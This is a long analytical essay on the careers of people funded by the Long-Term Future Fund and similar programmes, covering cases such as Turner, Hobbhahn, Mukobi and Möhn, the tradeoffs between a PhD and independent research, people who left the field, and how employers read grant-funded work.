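Zhang wrote that Anthropic had hired "some" of these researchers, which suggests more than one. Callum McDougall and Monte MacDiarmid, who also co-wrote the May 2024 paper at Anthropic, have the same names as LTFF grantees. In May 2022, McDougall and two others received $125,000 to study why neural networks develop separate modules. MacDiarmid and Lisa Thiergart later received $40,000 to turn their research on steering language models into an academic publication. Neither grant was for sparse autoencoders, so these may not be the people Zhang meant. Authorship doesn't show whether someone was a permanent employee, a contractor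 or a visitor.

### Alexander Turner's six grants

The Long-Term Future Fund also paid a team led by Alexander Turner to work on steering language models, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding something to its internal activity while it runs. Turner's relationship with the fund had begun in April 2019, when he was a PhD student. His first three grants, of $30,000 each, supplemented his PhD, according to the fund's May 2021 report. His 2022 grant supplemented a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic lab.

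These four grants, worth $121,500 in total, topped up other positions, so an employer would see a university and a research centre on his CV for those years whether or not he mentioned the LTFF. His experience is therefore a poor guide for someone who leaves a job to study alone.

Turner's early work was on impact measures, which are meant to limit an AI system's side effects. In 2019, Habryka thought this work very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because he liked how Turner worked and because researchers he trusted were excited about the results. Without their endorsement, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended a smaller one. By September 2020, he was still sceptical of impact measures but substantially more open to them. He also praised the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas,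 which many researchers neglect.

Turner had collaborated with DeepMind's AI safety team on impact measures before that first LTFF grant, so people at a frontier lab already knew his work. If he later took a job at a lab, the collaboration and the doctorate would explain it at least as well as the grants.

The grants may still have made him more productive. In the 2021 report, Gleave guessed that extra money for a PhD student on a low stipend buys additional productive work at about $50 to $200 an hour. At those rates, each $30,000 grant would have bought between 150 and 600 hours. The first grant may have bought more than that, because it replaced income from teaching, which directly freed working time.

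The largest grant, $220,000 that the fund approved in April 2023, was to cover Turner's full stipend for a year, so he would have depended on it more than on the earlier ones. The fund had not yet paid it when it published its report. The ARM Fund later listed it among the grants its team had recommended, but that doesn't establish that Turner spent the year on the grant. Neither source covers his next job.

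### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

In February 2022, the LTFF gave Marius Hobbhahn $30,103, which the ARM Fund describes as a nine-month stipend (about $3,300 a month) for independent AI safety research alongside his doctorate at a Max Planck research school. In May 2022, he received a further $50,000 to pilot a programme for approaching promising people and encouraging them to move into AI safety sooner.

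Hobbhahn became chief executive of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo existed by September 2023, when Sharkey gave it as his affiliation on the sparse autoencoder paper, so Hobbhahn went from his first LTFF grant to running an organisation in at most about 19 months. *TIME* included him in its 2025 list of influential people in AI, and he was still chief executive when MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme.

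He gives the main credit to MATS rather than to his grants. In the same advertisement, MATS quotes him as saying, "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Hobbhahn is an alumnus and a mentor of the programme, and MATS chose the quotation to attract applicants, so some caution is sensible. But he is better placed to judge than anyone outside Apollo, and "almost certainly" is a strong claim. He doesn't say in the quotation whether MATS helped him find co-founders, gave him time to plan or made funders take him more seriously.

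If Hobbhahn is right, the LTFF may deserve more credit for supporting MATS than for supporting him. It gave MATS about $300,000 in 2022 for its second programme, when junior researchers still had few places to try alignment work with a mentor. His own stipend might have mattered too, for instance by giving him research to show when he applied to MATS, but he could have got in on the strength of his PhD.

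Jessica Rumbelow's case is easier to interpret because the LTFF's $195,000 grant was explicitly for starting her organisation, Leap Labs, which MATS also lists among those its alumni founded. Neither of Hobbhahn's grants was for founding an organisation, so anyone searching the LTFF's list for seed funding would miss Apollo.

Founding an organisation can also affect more careers than taking a job does. If Apollo would not have existed without some earlier grant, that grant helped to create jobs for Apollo's staff as well as for Hobbhahn. But the number of staff is a poor measure of the grant's effect, because many of them would probably have found other work in AI safety. Founders also sometimes leave. By June 2025, Sharkey described himself on his LessWrong profile as a former co-founder of Apollo who now worked at Goodfire.

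### Adam Shimi's year of support

Adam Shimi had already finished his PhD, so his $60,000 grant was a main source of support, unlike Turner's early grants or Hobbhahn's stipend. It came to $5,000 a month while he looked for a permanent position, which makes his situation more like that of someone who has left a job.

Shimi's academic record gave the fund only moderate confidence. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, his work on distributed computing had six citations at the time, though one paper had appeared at what Gleave understood to be one of the field's best conferences. Gleave relied more on what Shimi had written about alignment since finishing his doctorate. He particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He thought universities and companies gave researchers too little incentive to write such reviews.

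Shimi planned to write more of them and to look for a formal definition of goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everyone accepted, but thought that trying could expose assumptions researchers hadn't noticed. The project also suited someone with a background in theory, and Shimi could publish parts of it as he went, so potential employers would have something to read before the year was over.

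Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, mentored Shimi for about an hour a week. They had been working together since mid-2020, well before the grant. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the LTFF during that funding round but took no part in the vote or the final discussion, which was a reasonable way to handle the conflict of interest. Even so, few applicants with six citations in another subject would have had a collaborator the fund already trusted so much.

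The fund's report came out too early to show whether the grant achieved its purpose. The best evidence would be the date of Shimi's first offer from an organisation and whether the people who made it had read his work from that year. An offer that came through Hubinger, or through posts Shimi had written before applying, would be much weaker evidence that the grant helped.

### How much credit the grants deserve

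Everyone described above had other advantages besides a grant, so we cannot separate the effect of the grant from the effect of those advantages. Turner, Hobbhahn and Shimi had a doctorate or were working on one. Hobbhahn and Cunningham took part in MATS, and Cunningham also had experienced collaborators.

Funders made some of the grants partly because of these advantages. Gleave was willing to fund Shimi partly because he had a mentor, and Habryka was willing to fund Turner because other researchers vouched for him. Their later careers therefore aren't evidence of what a stipend alone would do for someone else.

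Different funders may also count the same success. Riggs and Huben both worked on Cunningham et al., a paper that had 1,062 citations by May 2026. The LTFF supported Riggs, Open Philanthropy supported Huben, and both the LTFF and MATS supported Cunningham. MATS lists Cunningham as its fellow on the paper, and the LTFF presents the same line of work as an example of what its grantees achieved. Neither is wrong to do so, but if someone added up the best careers each programme reported, Cunningham would appear at least twice.

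With several funders available, any one grant is less likely to have been essential. If the LTFF had turned Cunningham down in 2023, MATS might have found him other money, or Open Philanthropy might have supported him as it did Huben. But the LTFF was paying people such as Riggs before anyone knew that sparse autoencoders would attract so much interest, and early money is harder to replace than money for a project that has already produced results.

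Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart contributed equally to the paper, but its success didn't lead them to the same next step. Within about eight months, Cunningham was at Anthropic, Riggs had another grant for sparse autoencoders, and Ewart had funding for a MATS extension on a different safety method. Anthropic didn't necessarily reject the other two. Ewart's first grant was for part-time research, so he may not have wanted a full-time job yet, and Riggs may have preferred to remain independent.

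Even when a grant leads to a job, the benefit to the field may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic wanted more people for its interpretability team and might have hired someone else if Cunningham had not been available. His grants would then have added the difference between his work and that person's, plus whatever that person did instead. The difference could still be large if few people knew the method, as was probably true of sparse autoencoders in 2023. That will be less true for someone who learns a technique after hundreds of others have.

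## Grants that led to a PhD

Turner and Hobbhahn were already working on doctorates when the LTFF first funded them. Other grantees start a PhD after the grant, which is appealing because it replaces a few months of funding with several years. Of the extension fellows who answered MATS's follow-up, 22% were doing a PhD. Gabriel Mukobi also went on to a PhD, but his LTFF grant had paid for a master's degree rather than independent work.

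### Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree

The $40,680 grant was for nine months of tuition at Stanford, from September 2023 to June 2024. Mukobi wanted to do technical research that would make AI easier to govern. According to Zhang and colleagues, he had a 4.0 grade average as a Stanford undergraduate, had taken six graduate-level courses, and had done difficult alignment internships, including one in David Krueger's lab. He had also started and led the university's AI alignment group.

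Mukobi told the fund that the money let him spend time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs. This suggests he would have taken the degree anyway, but with less time for research. Besides his four PhD offers, he reported several new publications and some favourable media coverage. He graduated in March instead of June, so he didn't need the whole grant. If the tuition was spread evenly over three terms, about $13,600 was left over.

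In May 2024, Mukobi described himself on his website as a research fellow at RAND, a policy research organisation, and an incoming computer science PhD student at UC Berkeley, advised by Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. His EA Forum profile (GabeM) still listed him as pursuing a PhD in April 2025. He is probably still a student in 2026, since American computer science PhDs usually take about five years, but the profile is the latest evidence of his position.

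He has continued to publish. *Gabriel Mukobi*, an online list of his work, includes at least 12 papers from 2023 to 2025. That total may be slightly too high, because *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* is listed as both a 2024 preprint and a 2025 journal article. Many of the titles are about evaluating or governing AI, so he might not count as an alignment researcher under a strict definition. But the fund had paid for roughly this kind of work, so it has little reason to be disappointed.

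It is less clear that the grant helped him get into Berkeley. Applications to American computer science programmes are usually due in December, about three months after the grant began. In comments on Manifund, apparently from that autumn, Mukobi wrote that his summer research was almost finished and that he was preparing it for workshops at the NeurIPS conference. A few months earlier, he had decided not to use Manifund money for a project because he was working with Krueger's lab and could draw on its funds.

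Three of the papers on his website appeared at NeurIPS workshops that December, so much of the research he could show to admissions committees must have been finished or well under way when the grant started. One studied whether language models would escalate conflicts when making military and diplomatic decisions. It appeared in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, according to *Gabriel Mukobi*, his page on the computer science research index dblp. The grant may have given him time to improve such papers, but he had started building his record without it.

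Mukobi's case doesn't show that unaffiliated research leads to a PhD place, because the grant paid for his degree, he was a Stanford student throughout, and he had worked with an academic lab before the grant began.

### How the fund compared a degree with independent research

The LTFF's managers were unsure how valuable it was to fund master's degrees in general. They decided by comparing Mukobi with marginal MATS graduates, those only just worth funding. The comparison was sensible because the fund also paid for MATS extensions. The same $40,680 would have covered nearly two grants the size of Aidan Ewart's extension grant.

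They concluded that Mukobi was better than the median MATS graduate at motivating himself and at working out which research directions mattered strategically. If they were right, he was presumably even further ahead of the marginal graduates. But people need these qualities most when they work alone, and a university gives its students deadlines and courses whether or not they are self-motivated. The comparison therefore supports funding Mukobi more than it supports funding master's degrees, and he might also have done well with a research stipend.

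The managers also reasoned that universities offered mental health safeguards and social support, and that Mukobi's familiarity with Stanford further reduced the personal risk. But he might get less mentoring relevant to alignment than someone in a MATS extension.

They thought these safeguards were better for master's students than for PhD students, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to a doctorate, which takes much longer and depends heavily on one supervisor. A master's degree ends on a known date, and the student leaves with a qualification even if the research goes badly.

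The managers also cited the credential's value for policy work, which is open to some doubt. Mukobi reposted on the EA Forum anonymous advice from someone who works in policy, who said that people mainly become trusted technical advisers by starting in a policy fellowship, a research job that informs policy or an ordinary technical job, and then gradually earning a reputation for being helpful. A few years of learning can be enough to become a leading expert in a narrow area, such as controlling access to AI chips. The advice doesn't mention a master's degree, though many employers offering these first jobs may well expect one.

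### Applying to a PhD from outside a university

PhD programmes generally ask for references from people who can judge an applicant's research, which is a problem for grantees who work alone. A paper helps, but an admissions committee can't easily tell from the author list who had the ideas and who did the work, so the committee still needs someone to explain what the applicant contributed.

Mukobi had many people he could ask for references. Each of the four papers he highlighted on his website had at least six authors, and he had worked in Krueger's lab as well as at Stanford. He hasn't said publicly who wrote his references or which papers mattered most, so we can only guess why Berkeley admitted him.

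None of the other cases so far is a clear example of someone moving from unaffiliated research to a PhD either. Cecil Abungu received a PhD grant after a year of grant-funded research, but he spent that year at two organisations. The MATS extension fellows had mentors. Lummis planned to study on his own and then start a PhD, but it isn't clear whether he started one.

A better test case would be someone who worked without a university, employer or fellowship, was then admitted to a PhD, and could say who had vouched for them. It would help even more to know whether they had applied before the grant and been rejected. If they were rejected at first and admitted after a year of research, the research would be a plausible explanation, although they might also have written a better application or chosen less competitive programmes.

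A grantee who wants to do a PhD should probably spend part of the grant working with an academic or an established researcher. Arthur Conmy's six months with Neel Nanda would be a better model than six months of writing blog posts alone, even if the posts were just as good.

### Is a PhD a bigger risk than a year of independent research?

Some critics of the LTFF's caution about independent research think graduate school deserves more caution. In an EA Forum discussion of Gleave's high bar for long-term independent research, one critic argued that independent research was better than graduate school, partly because a PhD takes five to ten times as long. The critic wrote that a PhD can also waste a person's talent and make them miserable, and linked to a paper on graduate students' mental health. The critic concluded that a funder should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for graduate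 school.

One of the LTFF's managers disputed the arithmetic, because many people leave a PhD when it doesn't suit them. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a five-year PhD is a bad fit for somebody who has the same chance *h* of leaving at the end of each year. The expected time they spend on it, in years, is

(1 − (1 − *h*)⁵) / *h*

If *h* is 50%, they spend about 1.9 years on the PhD on average, and if *h* is 20%, about 3.4 years. They lose the full five years, which is five times as much as they would lose on a bad one-year grant, only if they never leave early. The critic accepted this point.

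The manager's reply only partly removes the worry. People may stay in an unsuitable PhD because their visa depends on it, they dislike giving up or they don't know what else to do, so *h* could be quite low for those who most need to leave. Even 1.9 years is nearly twice the length of a one-year grant. But some of that time may produce useful research, and many American programmes award a master's degree to students who leave partway through.

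The two also disagreed less than it first appeared. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. The manager believed the LTFF had funded far fewer people to attend graduate school than to work independently, but had not made a detailed count. Still, the manager thought independent research was a serious trap for certain people, who could waste a lot of their ability and have a bad time. The manager saw no great default path for people who wanted to work on the long-term future, and thought graduate school was a fine choice for some of them.

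The critic then suggested telling independent grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times but wasn't sure. It seems a good idea, since an independent grant is a cheap way to test whether research suits someone only if they feel free to stop if it doesn't.

A year of working alone tests whether someone can choose problems and keep going without a supervisor or colleagues, which is not quite what a PhD requires. Some people who fail at this would do well in a good lab, so failing doesn't show that they are unsuited to research. A successful year is more informative, because a student who can work alone will probably also cope with a supervisor who is rarely available.

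### Do PhDs steer people away from basic alignment questions?

PhDs also came up in a LessWrong discussion about funding talented young researchers for several years without requiring a detailed plan. One participant, who had money to give away through Manifund, thought this sounded a lot like paying for more exploratory PhDs in AI safety, and quoted an argument in favour of them. According to that argument, students get three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, long enough to try at least two risky research agendas. Their supervisors want them to succeed because supervisors' reputations depend partly on their students, and the pressure to publish teaches students to explain and defend their work to other machine learning researchers.

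Critics saw the pressure to publish as the main problem. They wanted young researchers to look for new approaches to the core of the alignment problem, and they didn't think academia had journals, conferences or professors able to judge such work. A student who tried it would have to ignore the opinions of almost everyone around them, including their adviser. It is easier to run another familiar experiment that reviewers will understand than to spend two years on a question that may have no publishable answer.

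One critic thought that machine learning professors were not currently solving the fundamental problems in alignment at all, so a student could not expect to join a promising programme and complete it. The critic ranked Krueger among the most suitable supervisors and thought his lab did useful work, but considered it highly unlikely to find new approaches to these problems. Good answers to perhaps five or ten of the 213 research problems in a published list might lead to meaningful progress on the fundamental ones, the critic guessed. The critic considered a PhD in mathematics more promising, but only in rare cases.

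The participant with the Manifund money replied that students could protect themselves by getting funding that didn't depend on their adviser, such as the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, and by working from one of the AI safety offices in cities such as Berkeley, Boston and London.

Another critic answered that the fellowship requires an adviser who will support the student's safety research and a technical specification of the proposed work. Both requirements are reasonable, but someone looking for an entirely new approach can't specify it in advance, and professors have an incentive to promise support to get a funded student. The critic knew about a dozen of the professors on the fellowship's list at least slightly, and only one or two of them seemed likely to welcome a truly exploratory student. The critic suggested that funders say plainly that the purpose is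 to find new approaches and that they won't judge the work by academic success. That would be easy to do, but it wouldn't change what the student's department or later employers look for.

The participant with the Manifund money was no more confident about the alternative of giving people stipends for one to three years with no questions asked. Even with far more to give away, they weren't sure this would be right for people who lacked mentorship, useful feedback and sometimes access to the most advanced models. Independent researchers avoid the pressure to publish, but they may have nobody to notice when an idea is wrong.

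The objection seems strongest for people who want to do basic theoretical work, and they should probably get an adviser's explicit agreement before they enrol. It applies much less to Mukobi, who works on evaluating AI systems and preventing their misuse. He can publish that research at ordinary conferences without giving up the questions he cares about.

The critic who doubted the value of Krueger's lab for core problems thought paying for a PhD was a bad idea for a funder that wants new approaches, but made more sense for one that wants incremental progress and a respectable list of publications. The critic also accepted that a PhD could be a good choice for the student, because few other arrangements provide stable funding for several years.

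## Grantees who left alignment research

Richard Möhn, who wrote the job description in which an independent researcher reports to nobody, had nine months of funding, whereas a PhD student can usually count on several years. He left the field soon after the funding ended. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains what he tried, what he thinks he did wrong and why he stopped.

### Richard Möhn's four years

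Möhn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades, but did not immediately continue studying. In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University in southern Japan, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation.

From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. To persuade BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, to hire him, he began implementing a known planning algorithm. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit. Ought didn't hire him, but he wrote improvements to one of its programs.

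Möhn left his part-time job around the end of 2018, when Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, agreed to fund him. The money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, which would come to about $45,000. From this he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding. He wrote another program, drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time and ran some experiments.

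The grantee, who goes by rmoehn online, wrote that the results weren't obviously good enough to make Christiano continue. rmoehn applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May. He knew of no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely, and he didn't want to leave Kagoshima for family reasons. On March 12, 2020, he announced that he was leaving alignment research. Five days later, he added a note to his job description saying that it no longer applied.

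Möhn describes the requirements of independent research as a set of loops. Funding gives a researcher time to study, get results and build relationships, and funders look at those results and relationships when deciding whether to pay for more time. Someone who finishes a grant with too little of either can't easily get the money to produce more.

Möhn stopped doing alignment research in March 2020 for lack of money, but that doesn't fully explain why he didn't start again. He could have gone back to part-time work and filled the gaps in his knowledge, as he had tried to do in 2017 and 2018, but he didn't feel like it. After four years of doing what he thought he should do, he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He liked software because he could tell whether it worked, while research always left him doubting whether he was being useful.

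### His mistakes, and a missing mentor

Two weeks after the announcement, Möhn added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably aiming for results and a job from the start. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning properly, he would have produced results faster in 2019 and might have kept his funding. Job applications made this worse, because each could take up to a week.

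By December he had partly changed his mind. He thought that learning through projects was perhaps fine, but that he should have stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch each time. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, instead of machine learning, which had seemed more relevant to alignment.

A newcomer who believes the first explanation should study for a couple of years before starting research, while one who believes the second can start a project right away. Möhn's experience doesn't show which explanation is right, because he tried neither approach. He may also have been unlucky, since funders' decisions depend on how much money they have and who else applies.

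In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing people early in their AI safety careers, asked its author what could have made his career sustainable. He wished he'd had a patient mentor from early 2016, with time for a weekly video call. He thought the mentor should have noticed how little machine learning he knew and told him to study for a year or two. Four years later, he still didn't know how to find such a mentor. Adam Shimi had roughly this arrangement with Evan Hubinger, and it helped persuade the LTFF to fund Shimi.

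Möhn told Linsefors that he thought he would continue if he had more money, especially with a collaborator who knew the mathematics and liked reading papers. Linsefors suspected that most people in his situation would quit after a few years unless they got better support, but she called this a wild guess and had only just begun her interviews.

### The engineering job he could have taken

Another commenter agreed with Möhn about the danger of chasing results but thought his job search had been too narrow. The commenter suspected that most people would have about the same overall impact whether they joined an AI safety team straight after university or first worked as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two. The commenter was sad that Möhn hadn't taken such an engineering job, since Möhn enjoyed that kind of programming.

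Möhn agreed, replying that he no longer remembered why he had dismissed the possibility. An engineering job would have given him an income, colleagues who could correct him, the skills he was trying to learn alone, and experience that employers outside the field recognise. *I'm glad I joined an experienced 20 person organization* makes a similar point about working at an organisation instead of on "independent grant-funded experiments".

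The main risk is that people who take such a job never return to alignment research. When a later LessWrong discussion turned to whether junior people should take ordinary AI jobs, one participant warned that the people around us change our beliefs more than we expect. They knew someone who disliked advertising, grew more favourable to it after joining Google, and changed back after leaving, without having heard any new argument. This is only an anecdote. The risk was probably smaller for Möhn than for most, because he had already spent four years outside alignment organisations without losing interest.

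After leaving, he considered spending three months improving his machine learning skills and then applying for engineering jobs, so that he could return to alignment later. He noted that this was the commenter's suggestion, "only four years late". But the pandemic had begun and he didn't want to risk his income, so he took a software engineering job as soon as he could. He considered the job high-impact, though it apparently didn't concern existential risk. He doesn't say whether his alignment work helped him get it.

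Möhn soon returned to AI safety work, coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021. In February 2026, his LessWrong profile still featured *I'm leaving AI alignment*, but it also directed readers to examples of projects "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, a charity that handles accounting, grants and staff administration for AI safety projects. The profile doesn't give his job title, but he seems to work at Ashgro or to have worked there.

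If so, he has ended up doing roughly what he told Linsefors he was good at. He had said he could contribute more through software development, process, management and people than through mathematics. As with Bryce Cai, whether he counts as working in the field depends on when the survey is taken, though a strict count of alignment researchers would exclude him in both 2020 and 2026.

### Four other attempts

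*I got into AI at the worst time possible* describes a less settled outcome. In autumn 2022, its writer left a cybersecurity job with an LTFF grant, planning to spend a year learning to do alignment research. ChatGPT came out two months later, and the field soon became much more crowded. AI safety organisations that turned the writer down usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each job.

The writer concludes that an applicant's chance is at best one in 400. That is the average for a single post, and the writer's own chance was probably better, since they had sometimes reached the final interviews at big labs. But none of those labs had hired them. They had done some temporary work for an underfunded organisation and briefly run an AI startup, and couldn't tell whether to keep trying or whether that was leading to permanent unemployment. They also feared that AI would take over the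 software and security jobs they used to do.

One reader suggested security work that helps AI safety, such as protecting AI models from theft. According to a comment in the same discussion, this work was probably extremely useful and short of people who knew about cybersecurity and cared about alignment. If that was right, the grant had paid someone to stop using a scarce skill and compete in a field with hundreds of applicants per job. A funder could reasonably ask such an applicant to look for safety work in their current profession before paying for a year of retraining.

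A relevant degree doesn't necessarily lead to a job. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, written in 2026, is by a philosophy graduate who had worked as a software developer for about five years, then took a master's degree in Canada to move into AI policy. Scholarships, rather than an alignment grant, paid for the degree. The writer completed a thesis and a government internship, sent research summaries to a senior official and had access to internal job listings. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, but didn't get any interviews.

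The writer gave three reasons: there were few jobs in Canada, they had little direct policy experience, and they hadn't worked out how to convince employers that anyone needed a translator between researchers and officials. People in both groups had told the writer they sounded very well qualified. But these people were judging ability and had no post to fill, like the MATS mentors who expected many fellows to be capable of getting lab offers. A year after the internship, the writer no longer had the energy to continue. They didn't expect to regret the attempt, partly because it had reminded them what it was like to be good at something.

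t14n, in *t14n's Shortform*, gave up after several years of trying to do both research and engineering for AI safety. The post mentions no grant, so it is useful only for comparison. t14n blamed a lack of skill but also thought the field had few places for people of middling ability. In other fields, teachers and laboratory technicians can earn a living while they improve. Someone replied that it is much easier to be a valuable member of the AI safety community than to work in the field full-time, which may be true but isn't much help to someone who needs a salary.

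Jay Bailey's attempt could have ended the same way. He had been a software engineer for three to four years when he received an upskilling grant. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he describes getting little done at MATS, then switching to mechanistic interpretability and struggling with that too. During a two-week research sprint, he fell behind a much younger teammate and gave up. He realised that this kind of research didn't suit him, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it.

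Bailey spent the time helping Joseph Bloom, whose interpretability research the LTFF also funded. Bloom was better at the research and probably at the engineering too, but his advantage in research was larger, so Bailey took over engineering tasks to let Bloom do more analysis. Towards the end of the year, Bailey applied for jobs testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and the UK government's AI task force hired him.

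| Writer | Support | What stood in the way | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möhn | Nine months from Christiano | Money, no mentor, location, gaps in knowledge | Apparently at Ashgro, February 2026 |
| Former cybersecurity worker | LTFF upskilling grant | Competition for jobs | Unsure whether to continue, after 2023 |
| Policy graduate | Scholarships | No interviews, location, little policy experience | Had stopped trying, 2026 |
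| t14n | None mentioned | No suitable job | Had given up, undated |
| Bailey | Upskilling grant, then six months for interpretability | Poor fit with interpretability | UK task force, about to start in 2024 |

None of these people stopped because they decided AI safety didn't matter. Möhn even tells readers in the full title that they had "better stay". Bailey is the clearest case of poor fit, but he solved it by changing subfield. For the others, the immediate obstacle was that nobody would pay them to continue, so it is hard to say whether they would have done well with another year and a good supervisor.

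### Why so few people write about leaving

Grantees who take jobs at labs soon appear on the labs' papers, but nobody publishes a list of those who left the field. We learn about them mostly when they choose to tell us, and they have several reasons not to. Announcing a failure to people whose opinions they value is unpleasant. Those still applying for safety jobs may worry that employers will read a post about leaving, and those who have moved on may no longer visit the forums. The former cybersecurity worker, who wrote under a pseudonym, rarely allowed themselves to complain even in private.

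MATS found that 17% of the extension fellows who answered its survey were not employed, but that figure doesn't show what each person tried or why they stopped. Readers thanked Möhn for showing what it looks like when things don't work out. Bailey wrote his account partly so that others who were struggling could compare themselves with him, and partly because people otherwise see mainly the field's most impressive results. However, people who write such accounts may be unusual in having the time and confidence to analyse their mistakes in public.

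### When an early exit is a success

The policy graduate thought that a lot of people need to try and fail for some to succeed. A former participant argued in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that, at worst, people find out they don't like one kind of safety research. The participant estimated that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS. If a cheap trial sends someone back to a career that suits them better, both they and the funder benefit, even though the placement rate falls.

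Suppose 100 people want to do alignment research, and 50 of them are unsuited to it and would each take four years to find out. If 30 of them find out during a six-month grant instead, they save 3.5 years each, or 105 years in total. But the same six months might discourage 10 of the other 50, who would have done well, perhaps because they were lonely or had no mentor. If those 10 would otherwise have each worked in the field for more than 10.5 years, the field would lose more years of good research than the others save.

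Möhn worked mostly alone, so his attempt was a poor test of how he would have done in a good lab, and it took four years. Bailey learned more from a two-week sprint, which would have been even more useful if he had done it before accepting six months of funding.

Deciding in advance when to stop also helps. Bailey's loose plan was to leave if he couldn't get a job in the field and was turned down for funding twice. By that rule, Möhn would have left in 2020 too. The rule keeps someone from giving up after one bad month or drifting for years, but two rejections are weaker evidence when funders are short of money, as the LTFF was in 2023.

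Leaving early carries little risk only if the person can return to paid work. Möhn found a software job during a pandemic, but the former cybersecurity worker feared that their old profession was disappearing. One reader of that account suggested that more people keep an ordinary job three or four days a week and work on AI safety for the other one or two. Progress is slower that way, but Sean Peters published his first study before he received any grants. He could have stayed in software if nobody had funded his next study.

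## How employers read a year of grant-funded work

A grantee who needs a job after the grant, in AI safety or back in software, has to explain it to an employer. An AI safety organisation may know the funder and perhaps the grantee's mentor. A frontier lab may know the research, but it can also hire engineers with years of experience on large commercial systems. Most other employers won't have heard of the Long-Term Future Fund or alignment research, and some may see the grant period as a CV gap.

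No published study seems to have tested how employers respond to an alignment grant on a CV, so the evidence is indirect. AI safety employers have described what they look for, and researchers have sent fictitious CVs to ordinary employers to see how they treat gaps and self-employment.

### What AI safety organisations ask for

*Survey results*, a September 2025 newsletter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the hiring needs of 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. These leaders strongly emphasised doing work in public, such as projects, blog posts, videos or useful tools, because employers need to see that an applicant can do the work and is energetic and reasonable. They also recommended going to events and joining established programmes, with BlueDot's courses at the top of the list.

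MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees put most weight on having worked directly with an applicant, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. They found either far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Generic academic references had little value because, in one interviewee's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

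The interviewees' caution comes from a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few junior people well, so many organisations look for someone who needs little supervision and feel they must avoid a bad hire. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his new team, describes the same problem in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He has to check a stranger from scratch, so it is much easier to hire someone he already knows.

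The two sets of answers are consistent if employers notice applicants through their public work but choose whom to hire based on references. Neither set is precise, though. The newsletter doesn't include the number of leaders who gave each piece of advice, and MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions. MATS also runs a programme that supplies references, so it has an interest in the conclusion that references matter most.

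Some of these employers told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A year of independent research could in principle show the difference, if the grantee chose and finished their own projects and a mentor can vouch for the work.

Outside technical research, employers may not want a year of study. Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough background in AI for talented people, or for those with one to three years of relevant experience. An operations manager with a twelve-month upskilling grant might therefore do better to apply for jobs after two or three months.

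The leaders had trouble finding potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Working alone on a grant does little to prepare someone for the first two roles, because the grantee manages nobody and doesn't see how a government works from the inside. For policy jobs, MATS Research's interviewees considered time in a congressional office, think tank or agency far more valuable than a policy project done alone.

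### What frontier labs ask for

Frontier labs hire for two kinds of safety work. According to MATS Research, research staff try out new ideas, while implementation staff build them into commercial models without making those models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. People can't study implementation outside a lab, and the work requires senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Labs mostly fill implementation posts with engineers they already employ.

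A grant is unlikely to qualify someone for an implementation job. Research jobs are more open to outsiders, especially those with a strong commitment to the lab's mission or specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models or, in Cunningham's case, sparse autoencoders.

Labs and AI safety organisations also want people who can navigate a large existing codebase and coordinate with other teams. Someone who spends nine months writing their own experiments from scratch gets little practice at either. Contributing to an established open-source project would be better preparation, because other people have to review the code before they accept it.

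AI tools may make junior applicants' work less impressive. Organisations told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about which research to pursue. They also found that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. Replicating a published paper, a common goal of upskilling grants, probably counts for less now that an AI agent can write much of the code. The grantee may need to show why the experiment was worth doing and which of the agent's mistakes they caught.

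These are forecasts, and MATS Research told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. MATS Research also doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees worked at labs. For someone applying for a particular post, the job description is a better guide than this general advice.

### How other employers treat a gap

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent about 12,000 fictitious CVs to about 3,000 US job openings in sales, customer service and office administration. A quarter of the applicants still had a job. The researchers gave the rest an unexplained period out of work, randomly set between 1 and 36 months. They counted callbacks, meaning requests for an interview.

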